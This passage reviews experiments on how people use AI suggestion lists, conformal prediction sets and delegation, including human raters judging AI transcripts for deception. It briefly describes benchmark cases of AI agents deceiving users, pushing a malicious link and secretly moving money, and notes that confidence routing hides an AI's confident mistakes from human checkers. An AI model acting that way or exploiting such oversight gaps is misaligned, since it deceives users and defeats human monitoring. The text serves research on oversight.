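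People and models may find the same wrong answers attractive. The published accuracies imply that, on the held-out questions Sonnet got wrong, unassisted majorities were right only about 28% of the time on Liar's Bench and 36% on Attune, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Shared mistakes therefore seem to account for roughly half of the gap between guessing and the 11% and 16%. This estimate is rough because it compares majorities with individual responses and Sonnet's standalone answers with its lists.

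#### Reasons that give the ranking away

The model's reasons could explain much of the rest. In one Liar's Bench conversation, a user asks which statement about eating disorders fits their demographic group. The assistant picks "statistically less likely", which assumes the user is male. When the user then asks about their gender, the assistant replies that it has no information about it. This conversation is labeled deceptive, and all three unassisted raters agreed.

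Sonnet had given "not deceptive" a confidence of 95% because the assistant truthfully said it didn't know the user's gender. Its reason for the right answer was only that "one could argue" the earlier reply implied a male user. Two of the three raters with the list chose "not deceptive". They couldn't see the 95%, but they may have inferred from the difference in tone which answer the model rated higher.

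Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested the effect of reasons with random assignment. High-school graduates judged AI answers to science and maths problems that were too hard for them to solve, and half of the answers were wrong. The acceptance rates for wrong answers below follow from the published scores:

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
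|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and reasons for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and reasons for and against it | 68% | 47% |

One-sided reasons made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, while arguments on both sides helped people tell them apart. The evidence on wrong answers is weak because each condition had 25 people who judged four wrong answers each, so differences of five or six points could easily be due to chance.

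A top-k list on a yes/no question gives a reason for each side, but it may not work like the balanced condition because the reasons can differ in force. In the eating-disorder example, the list included a firm argument for one answer and a half-hearted one for the other.

#### When following the argument was reasonable

Accepting the model's argument isn't always careless. In another Liar's Bench question, a trading agent buys shares after receiving insider tips. It tells its manager that it didn't act directly on the inside information but considered the possible merger in its decision. This is labelled not deceptive because the message discloses the tips' role, and three unassisted raters agreed. Three raters who saw a list with arguments for both answers chose "deceptive", and they were less confident on average than the unassisted raters.

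Shi and colleagues conclude that the assisted raters had doubts but deferred anyway. The raters may instead have found the question close after reading two arguments, since the message plays down how much the tip mattered. Either way, a router would have sent this question to people because the model's confidence was below the fitted threshold, and that would have corrected the error only if the raters were unassisted.

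An Attune question shows the problem more clearly. Two replies about the harmful effects of music make the same four points, but one ends by asking about a film the user had watched. Sonnet preferred the other reply because the mention of the film seemed unprompted. All three raters with the list agreed with Sonnet, while all three without it chose the reply that mentioned the film, as the original user had. The raters couldn't see the earlier conversation, where the user may have mentioned a film. Sonnet's objection was sensible given what was on the screen, and the raters who accepted it may have reasoned well from incomplete information.

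### Splits that lose the question

Delegation can fail in different ways, most clearly when the task is split, before anyone answers a subtask. In one Hidden Agenda transcript, an AI tutor gives gardening advice while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the job of judging it into ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover plants, keeping cats away and similar matters. In a SHADE-Arena transcript, an agent secretly moves money to an unauthorised account. The split produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and the model answered all of them itself. In both cases, none of the subtasks was about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

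The subtasks for some BIG-Bench logic puzzles similarly left out the central step. GPT-5-mini translated each character's statement into formal logic with full confidence but never included a subtask for working out which statements could be true together, so the call that wrote the final answer had to do the hardest part.

A missing question can't explain every failure on deception, though. For Web of Lies, raters received two subtasks that did check the assistant's false claim, about sources and other possible motives, but the final answers were still all wrong. GPT-5-mini may have had the facts it needed and failed to combine them into a verdict. The redesigned delegation in the second study did much better on suspicious agents, but it changed too many things at once to show which fault mattered more.

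### Lookups, chemistry and steps that nobody checked

According to Xu and colleagues, delegation helps when a question breaks into independent parts and hurts when the parts have to be considered together. The FACTS Search questions that people got right with delegation mostly chain several facts that can be looked up separately. For example, one required finding a politician who joined a BBC council in the same year as two other events. People also got two Humanity's Last Exam questions right with delegation, one about a note in a Scarlatti sonata and one about the permeability of textiles. The subtasks may have given them a starting point for a search. But top-2 lists also produced two right answers on this set, so splitting the questions wasn't essential for progress there.

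On GPQA Diamond, the one question that delegation got right was a chemical synthesis carried out one reagent at a time. The 11 it got wrong required people to combine several expert constraints at once, for example, to interpret a molecule's spectrum or identify its symmetry. GPQA questions had about as many subtasks on average (7.1) as QuALITY questions (6.9), so the number of steps doesn't explain the difference from easier sets.

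The drop in accuracy on GPQA probably overstates the harm from splitting questions into subtasks, because the order of the options may have helped unassisted raters who guessed. But the model got more of these questions right when it answered them whole, so splitting them does seem to have done some harm.

The raters' lack of knowledge is another possible cause. A layperson who can't interpret a spectrum can't answer a subtask about one either, however well the split suits the problem. Xu and colleagues think gaps in knowledge matter more than the structure of these questions. This view doesn't fit well with their general rule about independent parts.

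On some GPQA questions, GPT-5-mini answered every subtask with a confidence of 0.90 or more, sent none to the rater, and then wrote a wrong final answer. The recomposition had no check that could catch a confident mistake in an earlier step.

The same process had a better outcome on QuALITY. Its 30 low-confidence questions produced about 208 subtasks, and raters had to answer only one of them. Xu and colleagues say at one point that delegation helped by directing people's attention to the right passages. Unless raters often chose to correct the model's steps, that can't explain much of the gain, which probably came from the model's own reading of the stories.

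### Pre-filled steps and different wrong turns

In the second study, the steps could also steer raters towards the model's opinion. In one example, an Attune user worries that writing for streaming audiences has changed the art. One reply engages with this worry and ends with a question. The other begins with generic reassurance and then uses much the same text as the first. The user and all three unassisted raters preferred the first reply.

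Gemini's subtasks were to decide which reply was more empathetic and which was better overall, with the second reply already filled in for both. Its output also mentioned that the replies shared most of their text, which might have counted against the generic one, but this didn't affect its conclusion. All three raters with delegation chose the second reply. Shi and colleagues think the steps looked like deliberation but only restated the model's preference.

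Saving effort is an unlikely explanation here, because the assisted raters took 57 to 347 seconds, compared with 27 to 80 seconds without help. On the eating-disorder question, the two valid timings with a list were 9 and 28 seconds, compared with 22 to 50 seconds without one. People can therefore end up with the model's answer whether they spend a short or a long time on the question.

The pre-filled steps may not have been the decisive cause either. Three other raters saw a top-3 list for the streaming question, with no subtasks, and also chose the second reply. On the question about music and the film, all three raters likewise chose the model's preferred reply under both forms of help. Seeing the model's view in any form may have been enough to change raters' answers on these two questions.

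#### The Danish director

Delegation can also lead people to different wrong answers. One FACTS question asks for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after an unnamed Danish singer-songwriter and 60 years after an unnamed Danish film producer. When Gemini answered the whole question, it correctly named Nicolas Winding Refn.

The raters with delegation never saw that answer presented as final. Each received a separate set of subtasks that started from a different person. One set started from Ole Palsbo, who was born in 1909, and that rater answered Thomas Vinterberg, who was born sixty years later, in 1969. Refn had appeared in the first round of subtasks with 60% confidence, but the second round included arguments against him. The other two raters started from people born in 1839 and 1863 and answered with two other wrong directors.

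This question requires a chain of lookups, the type of task for which delegation worked well in the first study. But the clues don't identify the people in the chain, so a wrong first guess leads to a plausible but wrong director. Splitting a question into subtasks is more useful when people can check each step without knowing the final answer.

This example is weaker evidence of harm than the others because delegation only reduced the right answers from one in three to none. The one unassisted rater who found Refn took almost ten minutes, and the other two gave different wrong answers, one of which was also Vinterberg.

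### Experiments that would separate the causes

Most of these explanations make different predictions, so fairly simple experiments could separate them, for example by varying when people see the advice. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries influenced people's ratings more when shown before user reviews than after them, while the reviews had the same influence in either position. A similar experiment could show a list to some raters at the start and to others only after they had worked on the question.

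The table lists a test for each set of rival causes. Every test requires random assignment except the one about QuALITY, which requires no raters.

| Rival causes | Experiment | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking, or a general habit of following the AI | Give each rater some suggestions that cite the passage to check and some that don't | If cost matters, raters reject more wrong suggestions only where there is a citation |
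| Suggestions replace work, or persuade people who have done it | Show the list before or after raters do their own work, and log their searches | If lists replace work, early lists reduce searching and late lists change few answers |
| Position, persuasive reasons or shared mistakes | Compare no list, a shuffled list without reasons and a shuffled list with reasons | Position favours whichever candidate comes first, reasons matter only when raters see them, and shared mistakes appear without a list |
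| The split loses the question, or recomposition fails | Add the deciding question to the same subtasks, and separately let a person write the final answer from the original steps | The first change helps if the question was missing, and the second if the model combined good steps badly |
| Chemistry doesn't split well, or lay raters lack the knowledge | Give chemists the same questions whole and split | If splitting is the problem, chemists do worse with the split questions |
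| People improved the QuALITY answers, or the model did | Run the same delegation process without people | If the score stays the same, the gain is the model's own |
| Pre-filled answers steer raters, or the choice of subtasks does | Give raters the same subtasks with the answers filled in or left blank | If the answers steer people, blank subtasks remove most of the effect |
| Different starting points cause the errors, or the question is simply hard | Give all raters one set of subtasks, or give each rater a new set | If starting points matter, raters with the same subtasks agree more often, including on wrong answers |

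## Experiments on lists of candidate answers

Researchers have run randomised experiments on lists for several years, mostly with tasks such as naming the object in a photograph. These tasks are much simpler than the questions in the 2026 comparisons, but researchers can vary the length of a list and measure exactly how often it contains the right answer. Many of the experiments use conformal prediction sets, whose length varies from question to question.

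### How to build a conformal prediction set

A designer first sets aside some questions with known answers and records the probability the model gives to each right answer. These probabilities determine a cutoff. For a new question, the set contains every answer whose probability is at least the cutoff.

Suppose a model names the animals in photographs, and the designer wants sets that contain the right animal at least 90% of the time. On nine calibration photographs, the model gave the right animal these probabilities:

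0.97, 0.92, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.60, 0.43, 0.28, 0.15

With nine photographs and a 90% target, the cutoff is the lowest of these, 0.15. Two new photographs then produce sets of different lengths:

| New photograph | Dog | Cat | Bear | Elephant | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Dog |
| Blurred | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.08 | Dog, cat, bear |

This works because, if the new photograph comes from the same source as the nine old ones, each of the ten is equally likely to be the one whose right answer got the lowest probability. The new photograph's set leaves out the right animal only if the new photograph is that one, and the chance of that is one in ten.

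In general, with n calibration examples and an error rate α, the designer scores each example as one minus the probability of its right answer. The designer then sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 examples and an error rate of 10%, that is the 90th score, so the cutoff is the tenth-lowest of these probabilities.

The coverage guarantee, which promises that the set will contain the right answer at a chosen rate, holds only on average. Sets with 90% coverage might contain the right animal 99% of the time for clear photographs and 60% of the time for blurred ones. The guarantee also fails if the new photographs differ from the calibration photographs, for instance because someone has changed the camera.

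A top-3 list also has a coverage rate, but the designer has to measure it afterwards and can't choose it in advance. The list also has three labels regardless of the model's confidence, whereas a conformal set is longer when the model is less certain and may contain only one label when it is confident.

People may still choose poorly from the set. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that researchers still know little about how people use these sets, and that decision makers may care less about coverage than about other properties, such as length.

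### When variable lists are shorter

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reported the first good test of variable-length lists against fixed-length ones. The preregistered trial randomly assigned each of 450 people one of three tasks and one of three kinds of help: none, a top-3 list or a conformal set. Each of the nine groups had 50 people.

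| Task | Model's first answer right | Top-3 list contains right answer | Conformal set contains right answer | Average length of conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an object photographed from an odd angle | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Name the emotion in a Reddit comment | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Classify a name in a Wikipedia sentence | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

Each person did 20 practice items and then 50 test items, or 100 test items for the photographs, which appeared for only 0.22 seconds. The screen always showed every possible label (10 for emotions and 20 for the other tasks), so people could reject the suggestions. It also showed how likely the list was to contain the right answer. People earned a bonus for accuracy and saw the right answer after each item.

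People with conformal sets were significantly more accurate than people with top-3 lists on all three tasks (p = 0.01, 0.02 and 0.0008), by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. The tests were one-sided, but the p-values remain below 0.05 when doubled. People with top-3 lists were clearly more accurate than people with no help on the two text tasks, but not on the photographs (p = 0.1).

Effects on speed were less consistent. People classified names significantly faster with conformal sets than with a top-3 list or no help. Response times did not differ significantly on the other two tasks, though people identified emotions fastest without help.

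On the emotion task, people scored 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with top-3 lists, even though the conformal sets contained the right answer slightly less often. In terms of the earlier list formula, coverage (C) fell, but the chance of choosing the right answer when it is on the list (s) rose by more. With conformal sets, people got about 41% of the items wrong, while the sets left out the right answer only about 8% of the time. At least four-fifths of the mistakes were therefore made when the right answer was on the list, so there was more accuracy to gain from shortening the list than from improving its coverage.

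Cresswell and colleagues then tested longer conformal sets on the emotion task with another 50 people. Accuracy was 56.9% with sets averaging 2.77 labels, versus 59.1% with sets averaging 2.49. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. People were about equally accurate on sets of the same length in both versions, but the longer version differed mainly in having fewer single-label sets, on which people were most accurate.

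Cresswell and colleagues also compared two models on the photographs, one right 61.1% of the time and the other 83.3%. The stronger model improved people's accuracy much more with conformal sets, which can shrink, than with top-3 lists. It produced more single-label sets, while people with top-3 lists still had to choose among three labels.

#### What the trial left out

A set with one label is a single AI answer, but the trial had no condition that always showed a single answer. Its results therefore can't show whether lists of varying length work better than simply showing the model's first answer with its confidence. They also can't separate the benefit of shorter lists from the benefit of knowing when the model is unsure, since the conformal sets provided both.

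People given conformal sets didn't achieve complementarity on either text task. On the emotion task, they scored eight points below the model's first answer. They couldn't simply copy that answer because the researchers hid the model's ranking and probabilities. On the photographs, people beat the model both without help and with every kind of help.

On photographs of objects that the model often got wrong, such as batteries and blankets, people with conformal sets tended to do worse than people without help. So although the sets improved average accuracy on photographs, they tended to reduce it where an independent human check would have been most useful.

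### When variable lists are longer

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, gave people a harder task, with 1,000 possible labels instead of 10 or 20. They randomly assigned 600 people to see no suggestions, the model's top answer, its top ten answers, or a conformal set with a 95% coverage target. People could also search all the labels and choose one the model hadn't suggested.

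Each person labelled 16 images, of which four were ordinary and 12 were heavily distorted, for example by blur, snow or frost. The model had been calibrated on ordinary images, so the guarantee didn't apply to the distorted ones. The researchers also divided the images into easy and hard ones, based on the probability the model gave the right label, and into those with smaller and larger conformal sets.

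Overall accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with one answer, 64% with ten and 66% with a conformal set. The three kinds of help were almost equal overall but did well on different images.

On hard ordinary images with smaller conformal sets, averaging eight labels, people scored 74.2% with the sets, 64.5% with ten answers and 55.6% with one. The uncertainty ranges overlapped, so the order isn't certain. When the sets averaged 51.5 labels, people who used them scored only 52.8%.

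On easy distorted images, the order was reversed. People scored 89.6% with one answer, 85.7% with ten and 79.5% with a conformal set. Every display contained the right label, so the extra labels could only distract people from it. The conformal set may also have done worse because it lacked the probabilities shown with the single answer and the top-ten list.

#### The hardest images

The hard distorted images are the best evidence on what happens when the model fails:

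| | No help | One answer | Ten answers | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Smaller sets (average 30 labels)** | | | | |
| Right label on screen | – | 0% | 60% | 90% |
| People's accuracy | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| **Larger sets (average 91 labels)** | | | | |
| Right label on screen | – | 10% | 20% | 90% |
| People's accuracy | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On the images with smaller sets, the single answer was always wrong, and seeing it lowered people's accuracy by almost seven percentage points. On the images with larger sets, a list of ten usually left out the right label, and seeing it lowered accuracy by 22 points, a drop of more than two-fifths from their accuracy without help. Because Zhang and colleagues assigned the displays at random, this is stronger evidence of overreliance on lists than the observational comparisons of 2026.

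Ten suggestions reduced accuracy more than one did, even though they contained the right label twice as often. Participants' descriptions of their strategies suggest why. Among people who saw one answer, 60% said they used the map of related labels to find a better match, compared with fewer than 30% of those who saw ten answers or a conformal set. People may find it easy to dismiss one wrong label and look for a better one, but see no need to search further when given ten plausible labels.

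The conformal sets avoided this loss, but people did no better with them than without help. The sets showed 91 labels and included the right one 90% of the time, so people still had to search a long list for the answer.

Each of these groups contained only ten images, so a different selection might change the results considerably. One sign of this is that people without assistance did much better on the images with larger sets, which should have been harder. Zhang and colleagues also used the correct labels to sort images into easy and hard. A working system wouldn't have those labels, so it couldn't sort images this way to choose the display that did best on each kind.

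#### Why the two trials disagree

The conformal sets helped for different reasons in the two trials. Cresswell and colleagues closely matched the coverage of the conformal sets and the three-item lists, but the conformal sets were shorter on average, so people had fewer wrong labels to reject. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, the conformal sets averaged more than ten labels in five of the eight groups of images. They helped where the added coverage mattered more than the added work, mainly on hard images for which the top-ten list missed the correct label.

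The mix of images also mattered. More than half of the ordinary images that Zhang and colleagues started with had sets of at most one label, but they deliberately used mostly distorted images in the experiment and balanced easy images with hard ones. This gave them more information about failures, but made long sets more common than they would be in everyday use. Cresswell and colleagues didn't test people on distorted images.

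Together, the trials suggest showing one answer when the model is reliably confident, a few when it is less confident, and perhaps none when a useful set would need dozens. Deciding to show none is the hardest, because the model must recognise that a case is unfamiliar. Fixed lists are particularly risky in such cases, because they are the same length as for familiar ones.

### Groups that gain less

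An average gain can also hide differences between the people the decisions affect. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, ran a second set of trials with 600 people. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a person for one second and had to name that person's occupation.

Ordinary conformal sets raised the odds of a right answer by 34% for photographs of younger people, but by 8% for photographs of older people. The share of sets that contained the right answer also differed by 11.4 percentage points between the best- and worst-covered age groups.

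Calibrating each group separately to equalize coverage shrank the coverage gap to 2.6 points, but it lengthened the sets for the groups that were harder for the model. The odds of a right answer were now 37% higher than without help for younger people and 9% lower for older people, though the drop could be due to chance. Separate calibration also widened the difference in benefit between men and women on the two other tasks, which involved written biographies and recorded speech.

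Cresswell and colleagues conclude that designers should try to equalise set length, which tracked people's gains much better than coverage did. That makes sense if choosing from the list is the main difficulty, as it was on the emotion task. It would be a poor rule where the list often leaves out the right answer, because a short list doesn't help if the answer isn't on it.

### Making people choose from the list

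In both trials above, people could reject every suggestion. In *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed requiring people to choose a label from the suggested set, as in the theory of Donahue and colleagues, and tested the idea in simulations. The argument for this design is that people often can't tell when to trust an AI, and they don't need to if they must choose from the set.

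When a person must choose from the set, the number of labels in it determines how much they decide. The AI effectively makes the decision if the set has one label, and the person decides alone if it contains every label. A forced choice therefore combines lists with case delegation, since the AI decides the cases where it is confident and gives the person a shortlist for the rest.

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compared forced choice, where people had to pick a label from the suggested set, with free choice, where they were encouraged to use the set but could choose "Other" and then pick any label. In total, 2,751 people gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 noisy images, with 16 possible labels. The model was right 84.8% of the time and unaided people 76.0%.

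At every competitive setting for the length of the sets, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the set than when they could also answer outside it. This is surprising, because people who are allowed to answer outside the set can still choose from it. The extra freedom helps only if people use it mostly when the set lacks the correct answer, and here they seem to have used it too often when the correct answer was in the set.

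To explain the result, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez counted the free-choice answers where the set lacked the right label but the person was right, and those where the set contained the right label but the person was wrong. There were fewer of the first kind. But the second kind includes wrong labels picked from the set, a mistake people could also have made under forced choice. A fairer count of the second kind would include only answers from outside the set. The direct comparison of accuracy is better evidence than these counts.

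#### Which labels to remove

The designer can tune the length of the sets to make people as accurate as possible, instead of fixing the coverage at a conventional 90% or 95%. Even then, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) shows that in many cases, no conformal method can build the sets that would make people most accurate.

One reason is that a conformal set adds labels in the order of the model's scores, which don't reflect what people find confusing. If people often mistake wolves for huskies but never for cats, the most useful set for a photograph of a wolf might leave out "husky" and keep "cat". The map application that offered Alice only the best and worst routes used the same idea. According to *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026), an algorithm that searches for better sets has improved human accuracy over standard conformal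 sets.

#### When the right answer is missing

If the set leaves out the right label, forced choice makes the person give a wrong answer, even if they know the right one.

Suppose people would get 76 of 100 images right alone. The system's shortlists leave out the right label on five images, and people get all five wrong, including three they would have got right alone. On the other 95, the shortlists raise the number of right answers from 73 to 88, so overall accuracy still rises from 76% to 88%.

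Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm and show how to estimate it before anyone uses the system. The estimate requires only people's unaided answers and the sets that the system would have shown. The harm is the share of cases in which people were right on their own but the set leaves out the right label.

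This estimate assumes that removing wrong labels never causes a person to miss a right answer they would otherwise have given. Nobody can check this directly, because the same person can't answer the same question for the first time twice. Experiments can check a weaker assumption, that shorter sets make right answers at least as likely on average. But this assumption gives only a range for the harm, often a wide one.

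When Straitouri and colleagues applied the method to the noisy images, every setting that restricted people's choices caused some harm. They could keep the harm below a chosen limit, but a limit of 1% ruled out the settings that gave the highest accuracy. The method also counts all mistakes equally, whereas a doctor might accept several missed minor diagnoses to avoid one missed cancer.

These harms are especially bad for oversight. When the set leaves out the right label, the model's top answer is also wrong, so in each harmed case the person would have corrected the AI. Forced choice prevents a human checker from answering "none of these", which is the answer they most need to be able to give. It suits systems meant to produce accurate labels much better than systems meant to catch the model's mistakes.

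#### A longer task

The newest of these experiments applies forced choice to a series of decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played 16,000 rounds of a game about fighting a forest fire on a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the AI chose which burning tiles the player could put out, and the player picked one of them.

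The AI scored every burning tile and offered the player those with scores close enough to the highest. A single setting controlled how close a score had to be. The strictest setting offered only the AI's top choice, and the loosest let the player pick any burning tile. Since these extremes amount to the AI alone and the human alone, a designer who tests the whole range should find a setting at least as good as the better of the two.

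On a measure based on how many tiles caught fire, players at the best setting did 29.7% better than players with a free choice and 2.3% better than the AI. This is complementarity in a task where the AI was already far better than people. But letting the AI play alone would have achieved nearly all of the improvement over unaided players.

People's small advantage over the AI is also probably a little overstated. Straitouri and colleagues tried 45 settings and reported the result for the best ones, and the best of many noisy results tends to look better than it is. Still, people outperformed the AI at several settings, so the advantage is unlikely to be entirely due to chance. Testing a new group of players at the chosen setting would give a less biased estimate.

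### Adding reasons for more than one answer

The labels in these experiments came without explanations, whereas language models usually explain each candidate. Earlier studies of such explanations had mostly discouraging results. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations for the AI's two leading answers, among other formats, on judging the sentiment of reviews and answering questions from a law-school admission test. Working with the AI made people more accurate, but explanations didn't add to that gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

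Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested a simple form of debate in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022). People who knew a long text wrote one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Other people, who hadn't read the whole text, then tried to pick the right answer from the two. The arguments didn't make them more accurate.

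Two-sided reasons can still reduce overreliance, as the small experiment by Palod and colleagues suggested. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, people who saw a model's arguments for and against a claim relied less on the model when it was wrong than people who saw one explanation did. However, they were not significantly more accurate than people with a search engine.

More recent work suggests that the content of the reasons matters more than their number. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, both right and wrong, while sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

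That last result may help explain when a list of reasoned answers works. The birth years in the Pelosi example contradicted each other, so people had a fact to check, but the reasons in the eating-disorder example differed mainly in tone. Asking the model to identify the fact its candidates disagree on and cite a source for it might be more useful than asking for the best case for each candidate.

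### From image labels to open questions

Most of the methods above need a fixed set of possible answers, which an open question doesn't have. A language model might write "Franklin D. Roosevelt", "FDR" and "President Roosevelt" as three separate answers. A designer has to merge these duplicates, as Shi and colleagues did, before the length of a list can indicate uncertainty. If the model never writes the right answer, no cutoff can add it to the list.

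Calibration is also harder when the task is overseeing AI systems. A company can collect thousands of labelled photographs that resemble the ones its system will see next month, but overseers often want to know about new kinds of behaviour, for which few or no labelled examples exist. As with the distorted images, the coverage guarantee no longer holds in those cases.

The people in the image experiments also had an easier job, because they could compare a label with a picture at a glance. Many learned the right answer after every item, so they could find out when the suggestions were reliable. A rater who checks a long transcript or an obscure fact may need ten minutes and never learn whether they were right, which probably makes overreliance more likely on open questions than on images.

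The damage from a bad list does seem to carry over from one task to another. The loss on the hardest images resembles the loss on FACTS in the second 2026 comparison, since in both cases the list seems to have led people away from a better method.

Forced choice is the least suitable of these designs for open questions. It helps when the sets almost always contain the right answer, as they can with 16 kinds of object and a well-tested classifier. In the first 2026 comparison, raters sometimes gave the right answer even though both suggestions were wrong. An interface that accepted only the listed answers would have prevented those corrections.

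## Experiments on delegating whole cases and single steps

Delegation, unlike a list of suggestions, leaves some of the work to the AI alone, and the results depend heavily on who chooses that work. A person can hand cases to an AI, an AI can hand cases to a person, or the two can divide the parts of a single case. Most of the experiments below concern whole cases.

### When people decide what to hand over

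In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues recruited 449 online workers to label 100 photographs each, with ten possible labels per photograph. An image classifier labeled 77.0% of the same photographs correctly. One group worked alone. Another could press a button to hand a photograph to the classifier. People in this group knew the classifier's overall accuracy but never saw its answers, and they earned five cents for each right answer, whether it was theirs or the classifier's.

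People working alone were right 71.7% of the time, and people with the button 74.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. If they had pressed the button every time, they would have been right 77.0% of the time.

A sensible rule is to keep a photograph if you know the answer and delegate it to the AI if you don't. People seemed to follow this rule only on easier photographs, which at least 70% of people got right without help. Within this group, they delegated the harder photographs more often. Among the rest, how often they delegated was unrelated to difficulty.

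To find out why, Fügener and colleagues ran a second experiment with 453 people, who rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group delegated as they liked. A second group was advised to delegate every photograph they rated below 4. For a third group, the software delegated those photographs automatically.

| | Photographs delegated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
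| Rule explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% |

People who learned the rule delegated more than twice as often, so dislike of the AI wasn't the main obstacle. But even enforcing the rule did no better than using the classifier alone. Fügener and colleagues attribute this to a lack of metaknowledge, meaning knowledge of what one knows. Among the harder photographs, people's average certainty barely changed as difficulty increased.

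People did have some sense of their own limits, though. In the free-choice group, they were right on 43% of the photographs they kept when they were least certain and 87% when they were most certain. The rule may also have failed because the photographs that were hard for people were hard for the classifier too. If people were also right on 87% of the photographs they kept under the enforced rule, the classifier was right on only about 59% of those it received. The classifier's actual accuracy may be higher, because some people seem to have overstated their certainty, possibly to stop the software from taking photographs away.

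In a third experiment, with 289 people, feedback barely changed how often people delegated and didn't make them more accurate. Those who saw the correct answer and the classifier's answer after each photograph delegated 12.4% of photographs, compared with 12.0% for those who didn't.

#### Judging the AI

People also need a good estimate of the AI's ability, which is hard to form when they use one system for many purposes. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied this in a preregistered experiment with 240 people. Each person did ten trials of each of three tasks: spotting grammar mistakes, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures.

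On each trial, people either answered the question themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the right answer. The researchers scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. They varied the order of the tasks and regularly asked people how likely the AI was to be right next time.

People carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. Those whose belief about the AI was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with a belief about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational standard. That seems too strict, because skill at one task can be some evidence of skill at another. In this experiment it was poor evidence, because the AI's accuracy differed so much between tasks.

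People also learned slowly within each task. To measure this, the researchers first asked how a right or wrong answer would change each person's belief, to gauge how firmly the person held it. Suppose someone thinks the AI is right 60% of the time and holds this belief as firmly as if they had already seen nine answers. After one wrong answer, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a belief) lowers it to 54%. Participants moved about half that far, to 57% in this example.

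These errors matter because people delegated more when they believed the AI was more accurate. According to the paper's abstract, confidence in their own ability also made people delegate less, but according to its introduction, this confidence had no separate effect.

### When the AI decides what to hand over

Fügener and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the classifier did the delegating. The remaining 146 people in the first experiment labelled every photograph alone, and the researchers later combined each person's labels with the classifier's. They used the classifier's label if its confidence was at least 71.7%, the average accuracy of unaided people, and the person's label otherwise.

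This simple rule gave an average accuracy of 87.0%, ten percentage points above the classifier alone. Only three of the 146 pairs did worse than the classifier. A perfect chooser would have reached about 89.9%, so the rule achieved roughly three-quarters of the possible gain, whereas the routers in the two 2026 comparisons achieved less than a tenth.

The difference probably comes from which items the models had low confidence on. The classifier's confidence must have dropped mostly on photographs that people could still recognise, whereas in the study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini's confidence was lowest on questions that people also got wrong.

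Pairs of a person and the classifier were still more accurate than either alone when Fügener and colleagues lowered the resolution of the photographs. The classifier's accuracy fell to 54% and people's was 48.1%, but the pairs reached about 63% at the best threshold. The researchers found this threshold after the fact, though the pairs did better than both the people and the classifier at every threshold below 0.95.

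Nobody in these pairs received work from an AI. People who get only the hard cases might find them more interesting or tire of them. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, reports, however, that Hemmer and colleagues found that delegation by an AI improved task performance and people's satisfaction, whether or not people knew the AI was delegating.

As with the confidence threshold in subtask delegation, the AI doesn't hand its confident mistakes to people, which is a serious weakness for oversight.

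### Choosing what to automate and what to show

An AI that hands its uncertain cases to people can also show them its assessment of each case. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) developed a method for choosing which cases to hand over and what to disclose about them, for questions with two possible answers. The August 2026 version adds a projection to newer models.

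The method starts with the AI's calibrated estimate x of the probability that a statement is true. An AI that decides alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger, so it is right 90% of the time when x is 0.9 or 0.1. The researchers show x to people and measure V(x), the share of answers people get right at each value of x. V reflects people's knowledge, effort and biases, so the designer doesn't need a separate theory of them.

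The AI should then decide the cases where its own accuracy is above V(x), and a person should decide the rest.

What to disclose depends on the shape of V. In the experiment described below, the researchers estimated that people would be right 73% of the time when they saw an estimate of 24%, 64% when they saw 57%, and 79% when they saw 81%. If 42 of 100 statements had an estimate of 24% and the other 58 had an estimate of 81%, people would get about 76 right if they saw the exact estimates, but about 64 if they saw only the average, 57%.

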